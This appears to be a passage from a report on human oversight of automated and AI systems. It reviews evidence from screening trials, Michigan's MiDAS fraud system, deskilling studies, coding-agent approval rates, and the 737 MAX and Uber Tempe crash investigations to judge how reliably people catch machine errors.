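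A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. People who can spot fake reviews little better than chance cannot tell which of the AI's verdicts are wrong, so their changes do more harm than good. The type of task also mattered. Combinations performed worse on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and better on creating things, such as text, though the average gain there could have been due to chance. Displaying explanations or the system's confidence made no clear difference, which is consistent with the individual experiments.

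In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) experimentally varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and the patient's history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not do so consistently. The results suggest that this was because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same image. The researchers calculated that assigning each case either to the AI or to a radiologist would usually be better than having a radiologist use the AI.

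An early trial with a language model followed the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult cases and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. Everett and colleagues' clinicians did about as well as their model alone, so a better way of working together can close the gap between aided doctors and the model, though it has not yet shown that clinicians add anything on such cases.

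But most of these experiments count every error equally, whereas the railway's target limits only missed cracks. A combination that is less accurate overall can still miss fewer cracks if most of the added errors are needless closures. To justify credit, a company has to compare the combination with the model alone on dangerous errors only.

The experiments are also older than the models now in use. As models improve, the machine will be better than the person at more tasks, and on such tasks the average reviewer made results worse. One way to keep a reviewer useful is to provide a second machine to help check the first. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise code that another model had written. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic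 alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

### What planted errors cannot measure

Researchers have to plant errors often enough to count them. Griffiths and colleagues' students met one every 15 minutes, Skitka's about every five and a half minutes, and nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong. On the invented railway, an inspector who reviews 200 proposals an hour would meet a missed crack about once every 250 hours, or roughly seven working weeks, which is longer than any laboratory keeps volunteers. A session of an hour or two also cannot reveal slower changes, such as the loss of skill that may follow months of relying on a model.

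The experiments also include only errors that the researchers thought of. When a written case contains a wrong diagnosis, the right answer is known, and somebody has checked that a careful reader could find it. The failures that a safety case most needs to cover may be of a kind nobody has seen, such as a crack that looks unlike any in the training data. How often people catch familiar errors gives little indication of how they would handle these failures.

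Laboratory results may mislead in either direction. A student has less reason to be careful than an inspector whose mistake could derail a train, but people also look harder when they know they are being tested. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the second effect in breast screening. They slipped 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases into a clinic's normal work over nine months, so that cancers remained rare. They also had radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single test. The radiologists missed 12 per cent of the cancers in the test and 30 per cent in the clinic.

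## Clinical trials and records from systems in use

In laboratory studies, researchers plant the machine's errors, so they can count every one that reviewers miss. No complete list of errors exists for a system in real use. A clinic learns of a missed cancer only when it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening, and a government office may never learn that it punished the wrong person. Trials and service records are therefore good for comparing whole arrangements under a normal workload, but they usually contain only part of the data needed to calculate a catch rate.

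### A model that removes the second reader

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a model called Transpara decided when one was enough. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the full trial, in which software randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. The model scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, and authority was divided as follows:

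- The model alone set the number of readers, one for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10.
- At least one radiologist read every examination, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests.
- Radiologists could see the score while reading. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after a first look without them.
- For roughly the riskiest 1 per cent, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

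The model therefore made a final decision about staffing and supplied information for the diagnosis. Because instructions backed its flag on the riskiest examinations, that flag was close to a proposal that a radiologist had to confirm.

| | With the model | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
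| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from the trial's final results, published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). An interval cancer is breast screening's closest equivalent to a missed crack that later breaks a rail. Screening misses the cancer, and doctors diagnose it before the next round or within two years of the woman's last one.

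Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, and interval cancers did not become much more common. The interval cancer rate with the model was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, and the upper limit of the interval, an 18 per cent increase, was just within that margin. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that the model reduces interval cancers.

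The rise in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, needs careful interpretation. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the model and 93 without it. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of about 420 and 355, although random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Without the model, some of the additional cancers would probably have been found only after follow-up ended, and a few might never have caused harm, but sensitivity counts them all as successes. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of these were of the most aggressive grade.

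### What the Swedish radiologists caught

An earlier safety analysis breaks the results down by score for the first 39,996 women in the model's group. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give these figures:

| Score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 |
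| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 |

The six cancers in the first row are clear examples of radiologists catching the model's errors. Radiologists had to read about 5,000 low-scored examinations to find each one, and people tend to miss targets this rare. The catch rate also depends on how many such cancers the radiologists missed.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes a Norwegian study in which researchers scored past mammograms with the version of Transpara used in MASAI and with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0 per cent of the interval cancers. If the Swedish interval cancers followed the same pattern, roughly 45 of the 82 scored below the top and so had only one reader. Many of these cancers were probably invisible at the time of screening. Lång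 and colleagues cite studies in which about 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers had left highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening and 44.5 per cent of the interval cancers. It had improved on the cancers radiologists already find, but not on the ones they miss. In Strigini and colleagues' reliability model, this is the less useful kind of improvement.

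Radiologists also often overruled the model, recalling only 38.9 per cent of the women in the riskiest group despite the instruction. Lång and colleagues credit the radiologists' final say with keeping false alarms down, and they are very likely right. But dismissing an examination was a wrong override only if the woman had cancer, so calculating the wrong-override rate requires follow-up of the women who were not recalled.

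The comparison is strong because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. However, the second reader in this region sees the first reader's verdict, so the model replaced a reviewer who was not fully independent. All the reading took place at one centre with mostly experienced staff and a single make of equipment, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial therefore supports removing one of two human readers in a similar setting. It does not show how much the remaining reader contributes, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the model without a radiologist.

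### A safety net for radiologists in Germany

The German PRAIM study kept both human readers. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use viewing software with a built-in model. The model made no decisions alone, but it tagged 57 per cent of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, a function called the safety net showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The radiologist then had to reconsider and either accept or reject the alert.

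The safety net lets radiologists judge an examination first, then alerts them if they may have missed a cancer, the error that matters most. Its record is unusually detailed. In the group with AI support, 3,959 examinations met the threshold for an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, because each woman had another reader who might have spotted the cancer independently.

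Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knew how many of those women had cancer. The researchers planned to examine these cases after two to three years. If the rejected alerts were a tenth as likely to be right as the accepted ones, they would include about 22 cancers, and radiologists would have dismissed roughly one correct alert in ten.

With the "normal" tag, radiologists check the model's decision, which is the more familiar arrangement. The model processed every examination, including those in the control group, so radiologists' findings on the tagged examinations can be compared between the groups.

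| Examinations tagged "normal" | AI-supported group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1 in 7,745) | 25 (1 in 4,287) |

Radiologists in the AI-supported group found cancers among tagged examinations at little more than half the rate of the control group. This is consistent with automation bias, especially since they spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert. But they sent just as many tagged examinations to a consensus meeting as the control group did, so they were not simply accepting the tag without scrutiny, and with 45 cancers in total, the difference may be partly due to chance. The groups also contained different women and different mixes of radiologists, and some radiologists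 in the control group had seen the tag in the worklist before choosing their software.

This freedom to choose was the study's main difficulty, because some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. That put more of the cancers in the control group. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 6.0 without it. After the researchers weighted the data to correct for these choices, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6 per cent, and recalls were about equal at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. They found the correction reliable in simulations and several other checks. Still, more than half of the reported increase in detection comes from the statistical adjustment, while MASAI relied on random assignment to make its groups comparable.

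Radiologists still did all the usual readings in PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the tagged examinations had been classified as normal without a radiologist reading them. Readings would have fallen by 57 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent, and detection would still have been 16.7 per cent above the control group. The 20 cancers that radiologists found among the tagged examinations would have been missed. Cancers that both the model and the radiologists missed are not counted in either scenario, so follow-up could change the model's error rate without changing the comparison.

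Other programmes keep the radiologist's verdict separate from the model's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the model's result, and a high score from the model could by itself send an examination to a consensus meeting. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the model found 4 per cent more cancers in that study than two radiologists did, with 4 per cent fewer recalls. Separate verdicts are also much better for measurement, because researchers can see which cancers the radiologist found and the model missed, and the model's score can't have influenced the radiologist.

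### Evidence for tools that work alone

Models that replace the human reader have been tested differently. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a general practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. No specialist reviews the photographs before the result takes effect.

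Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind this decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten practices, where existing staff operated the system after brief training. An independent reading centre judged each patient from wider photographs and three-dimensional scans of the retina, which gave it more information than the software had. The investigators' preset targets were 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. Among the 819 patients they could analyse, the system detected 173 of 198 cases of more than mild disease (87.4 per cent) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 other patients (89.5 per cent).

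This directly estimates the model's miss rate, about one case in eight, in the setting where doctors would use it. Because there were only 198 cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 82 per cent. That miss rate would be too high for a high-integrity safety function, but many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination that year, and the next annual test could detect a case the system missed.

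For assistive tools, the FDA has often accepted a reader study, in which clinicians judge old cases with and without the software. It authorised OsteoDetect, which marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays, a month after IDx-DR. The evidence included a test of the software alone on 1,000 images and a reader study with 24 clinicians and 200 cases. The clinicians detected about 80 per cent of fractures with the software, compared with 75 per cent without it.

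A study like that can show that clinicians do better on average with the tool, but not what they do when the tool misses a fracture, unless the researchers report those cases separately, as Alberdi and colleagues did for mammograms. Disease is also far more common in the study's cases than in a normal day's work, and the readers know they are taking part in a test. There is thus better evidence about the model's own errors for the autonomous system and about the combined result of clinician and tool for the assistive one, but no catch rate for either.

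Chest X-rays are a middle case, because the model works alone on some images and leaves the rest to people. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, a class IIb device that writes the final report when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal. Radiologists read only the remaining X-rays so, as with active moderation on the invented railway, they cannot catch an abnormal case that the device confidently reports as normal.

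In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran such a tool on X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals and compared the results with the judgement of specialist chest radiologists. The software would have correctly reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 8 per cent of the whole workload, and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. The hospitals' original reports were less sensitive, identifying about 72 per cent of the abnormal X-rays.

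The comparison favours the software, but the software and the radiologists did different jobs. A radiologist writing a routine report may leave out a harmless old scar that counts as abnormal in a study. The software was set to clear an image only at very high confidence, which kept its miss rate low but saved little work, because people still had to read most of the normal X-rays. The study used old images, so it could not show how radiologists would behave once the easiest normal X-rays were removed from their worklists.

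### Computer-only and staffed decisions in Michigan

Few organisations have published error rates for decisions with and without human involvement in the same programme. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did so after a scandal. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used a system called MiDAS to search for fraudulent benefit claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government* explains that MiDAS followed fixed logic trees, so it was not machine learning.

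When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It automatically found fraud if the claimant did not answer within 10 or 14 days. It also found fraud if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the person wrote that the mistake was unintentional. The system then demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take tax refunds and wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer a questionnaire in an online account she no longer checked, and received a bill for $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty.

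The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every fraud finding from this period that had not gone to appeal. The final figures are in its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

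An often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent came from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases.

The review covered only findings of fraud, so it does not establish that investigators halved the error rate. If an investigator caught an error and cleared the claimant, that case is missing from the table. Suppose 85 per cent of the referred cases were originally wrong, as with the computer-only ones, and investigators never cleared a real fraudster. The 12,650 or so findings upheld in the review would then be 15 per cent of about 84,000 referrals, and investigators would have caught 86 per cent of the errors. If investigators cleared nobody, the catch rate was zero and the referred cases simply contained fewer errors from the start. The table is compatible with both. The 86 per cent figure is hard to believe, since it requires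 more referrals than the total number of fraud findings in the review, but the table does not show how far below it the true rate was.

The agency did not refer cases at random, either. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), cases in the second group involved both agency staff and contact with the claimant. A claimant who can be reached can explain a discrepancy. Many in the computer-only group had presumably never seen the questionnaire, so they would have had more incorrect findings against them regardless of who made the decisions.

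Human involvement could also mean very little. The court explains that staff sometimes decided cases with the same logic trees, which treated a failure to respond as fraud. In one case, an agency witness stated that an examiner had made the determinations, but the file showed the system's own label, "batch", beside steps completed within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A consultant had earlier advised the agency to have examiners review the system's recommendations but send a case to a manager whenever they disagreed, a rule that makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

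Even careful staff could not catch an error that was part of the rules. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published three months before the final figures, gave reasons for the reversals among cases with staff involvement. In 72 per cent of these reversals, the agency had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who had worked for one month appeared to have earned money throughout the quarter. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who applied it correctly reached the same wrong result as the computer, so staff review provided no independent check on this error.

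A reversal does not prove that the claimant had done nothing wrong. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Other claimants won because their employers never supplied weekly figures. The review therefore measures how many findings the agency could defend afterwards, which is a sensible test for a penalty but a weaker check on accuracy than a biopsy.

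Michigan stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and later banned fraud determinations based only on discrepancies found by a computer. In January 2024, a state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement announced in 2022 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten during the first month may catch fewer a year later. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Many doctors now use software that draws a box around suspected adenomas on the video. When the software misses one, the doctor has to find it without help.

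*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was then active on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

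Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a seasonal change or a busier schedule could have contributed. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at nearly the same rate in both periods, though there were too few to rule out a meaningful change.

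A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
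|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Most of the gain that seemed to remain afterwards disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, because the three who did the most examinations in the last phase had also found the most polyps at the start. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone undetected.

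Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who rely on the software may search less carefully while they expect its help, but recover their skill once it is permanently removed. The Polish situation is more relevant to a safety case, because a reviewer has to catch errors while the model is in daily use.

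A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady over three years, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors also improve with three years of practice, which could mask a loss of skill. All three studies measure how well doctors search without AI, not how many of the software's misses they catch while it is running, and nobody knows how many growths the patients actually had.

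### Seeded threats and approval rates

Airports create the missing ground truth with threat image projection software, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, a message appears saying that the threat was artificial. If not, the software records a miss and notifies the screener. Supervisors can follow each screener's detection rate over months of ordinary work, which was not possible in MASAI or the colonoscopy studies. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used such records to show that accuracy declined during a session when bags arrived quickly.

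The rate applies to the images in the software's library. Screeners may come to recognise those images, and inserting threats makes threats seem more common, which improves vigilance. Real attackers also hide weapons in ways the library may not include. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested body searches and procedures as well as X-ray screening, so they are consistent with a good score on inserted images. But that score should not be taken as the performance of the whole checkpoint.

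Airport screeners also search each image themselves, without a model's verdict in front of them, so their detection rate is not a catch rate.

Makers of coding agents have much more data, but much less information about which decisions were correct. A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and many ask for permission before each risky step. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of these requests. Users' review could be excellent or worthless at that approval rate. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, users who reject 7 in 100 may have stopped the dangerous one, or may have rejected seven harmless requests and approved the dangerous one.

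Anthropic also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40 per cent among the most experienced. Users who do this have moved from the verified-proposal to the final-decision configuration by changing a setting. Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users. But an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, which is too late for a command that deletes a file at once. People also chose their own settings and tasks, so the difference between new and experienced users may partly reflect who kept using the product. To measure the catch rate, a company would have to insert harmless imitations of dangerous commands among the real requests, much as airports test their screeners.

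## Accidents in which a person was expected to catch the error

Trials and service records seldom include a fatal failure. Accident investigators start from such a failure and work back to what the designers expected a person to do about it. Of the three cases below, only the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car involved machine learning. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Patriot missile attacks on friendly aircraft involved conventional software, but the safety of those systems also depended on someone noticing their errors in time.

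### How assumptions about pilots set the rating of MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is high. Boeing countered this with a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. In manual flight with the flaps up, a high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

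The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reviewed how Boeing had assessed this function. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with ordinary control movements
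- countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength
- pilots would immediately readjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the control column
- pilots would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised, which includes cutting off the stabiliser's electric motor

Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing also had pilots test the failure in a simulator, but the simulator only moved the stabiliser the way MCAS would. The pilots did not have to deal with the other warnings a faulty sensor would have set off, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated the evaluation and kept the rating.

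The rating determined how much protection the design needed. Airworthiness rules do not allow a single failure to have catastrophic consequences, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could bring the aircraft down. A major rating did not rule it out, and corresponds to DAL C, two levels below the level for a catastrophic rating. Boeing had thus taken credit for the pilot in the hazard classification, the first step, and every later requirement was based on that classification. An applicant who cited the pilots to lower a machine-learning constituent from DAL B to DAL C would be doing the same thing.

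### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker went off during take-off, and the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. It did so more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered it each time, though not fully in the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

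Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a bad sensor reading and told pilots to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor and leave it off. This safeguard also depended on the pilots, and it did not prevent the second crash. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same fault, and their sensors differed by 59 degrees. They discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft's nose still tended to drop, so they had to keep pulling hard on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the electric motor was apparently on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the crash killed 157 people.

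Pilots had full authority over the stabiliser, and the Lion Air crew had several minutes to respond. Detectability failed first. Boeing expected pilots to see a runaway stabiliser, but they saw a stall warning, disagreeing instruments and a nose that dropped at intervals. The NTSB notes that none of this prompted either crew to start the right procedure at the first MCAS input. Training also failed, because nobody had rehearsed this combination of warnings. The Ethiopian crew apparently identified the right switches and still could not recover.

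The NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator had expected, and that the board's recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. That restraint seems right, because the board was asking whether the expectation had been reasonable for pilots in general, and two crews from different airlines had not met it.

### The crew that landed safely

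A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the crash, with the same sensor fault. Their stick shaker vibrated throughout. They too countered several MCAS inputs before they noticed that the aircraft was lowering its own nose. The captain cut off the electric motor, then switched it back on. The problem returned almost at once, and the captain cut off the motor for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and continued to their destination.

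Here the crew caught a dangerous automation error. The captain briefly switched the motor back on as a test, which showed that the motor was causing the trouble, something none of the warnings had shown. The crew still did not respond as Boeing had assumed, because they needed several inputs to recognise the failure. A third pilot was also in the cockpit, which may have helped.

Catching the error also protected only that one flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a light for another system. The NTSB's account of that report does not mention the repeated nose-down movements. The aircraft went back into service with the fault, and the next crew also had to catch the error.

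### What changed after the crashes

The FAA issued the emergency directive after the first crash and an order of prohibition after the second (FAA, 2021). The order grounded the aircraft in the United States until November 2020. The new MCAS software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the column. The FAA also required simulator training. Most of these changes reduce how much the aircraft depends on its pilots, which is a better remedy than asking them to respond faster.

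The NTSB made seven recommendations, all to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every warning that could accompany a failure, and other manufacturers to do the same wherever they had assumed an immediate and correct pilot response. It also asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators, develop methods to test such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules. In the last two recommendations, it called for displays that show pilots which action to take first when several warnings sound together, initially as a design standard and then as a requirement.

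A joint study by the FAA and industry concluded in 2002 that no method existed to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the processes for validating assumptions about pilots needed improvement. Boeing assessed MCAS more than a decade later, under guidance that still let a manufacturer assume pilots would respond correctly.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system in the car combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the development of such systems as reliant on machine learning, and reconstructs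 how the software interpreted the sensor data on the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | None |
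| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognises an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Under a design rule, it discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's test drivers encountered them regularly. Either a better classifier or a different tracking rule might have prevented the crash.

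Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to about 0.7 g, roughly three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software waited for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. This delay was supposed to give the operator in the driver's seat a chance to take over, but the car gave no sound or light to signal that it had begun. If a collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

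### Two to four seconds

The operator had instructions to watch the road and the system, keep both hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. During the trip, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The last glance down began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

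The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The road had street lighting and nothing blocked the view. In a later test at the site, a police officer driving the same car could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that long distraction is a typical effect of automation complacency, and that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. The findings about complacency are in some tension with naming the operator's failure as the probable cause, though the board listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against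 complacency as contributing factors.

Most of the usual conditions for crediting a person were present. The operator could brake at any moment and had an independent view of the road through the windscreen. Three weeks of training had included dummies that simulated pedestrians, though the company added fuller training on distraction only after the crash. The weak point was detectability, because nothing in the car indicated that the software kept changing its classification of an object ahead. The operator could discover the error only by watching the road continuously. Anyone who relied on the alert had a fifth of a second to respond, which also failed the time condition.

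Uber could have found out that its operators were not watching the road. Every car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, usually after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash.

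Uber had removed other safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking in autonomous mode, because their radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed perfect sensors, a car with these systems on avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left the operator as the only protection if the self-driving system missed a pedestrian.

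When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two operators in each car, left the Volvo systems on, and removed the one-second delay. A camera alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The software also kept an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new version began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The NTSB asked US regulators to require safety assessments from companies that test such cars, including adequate monitoring of any operators.

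### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

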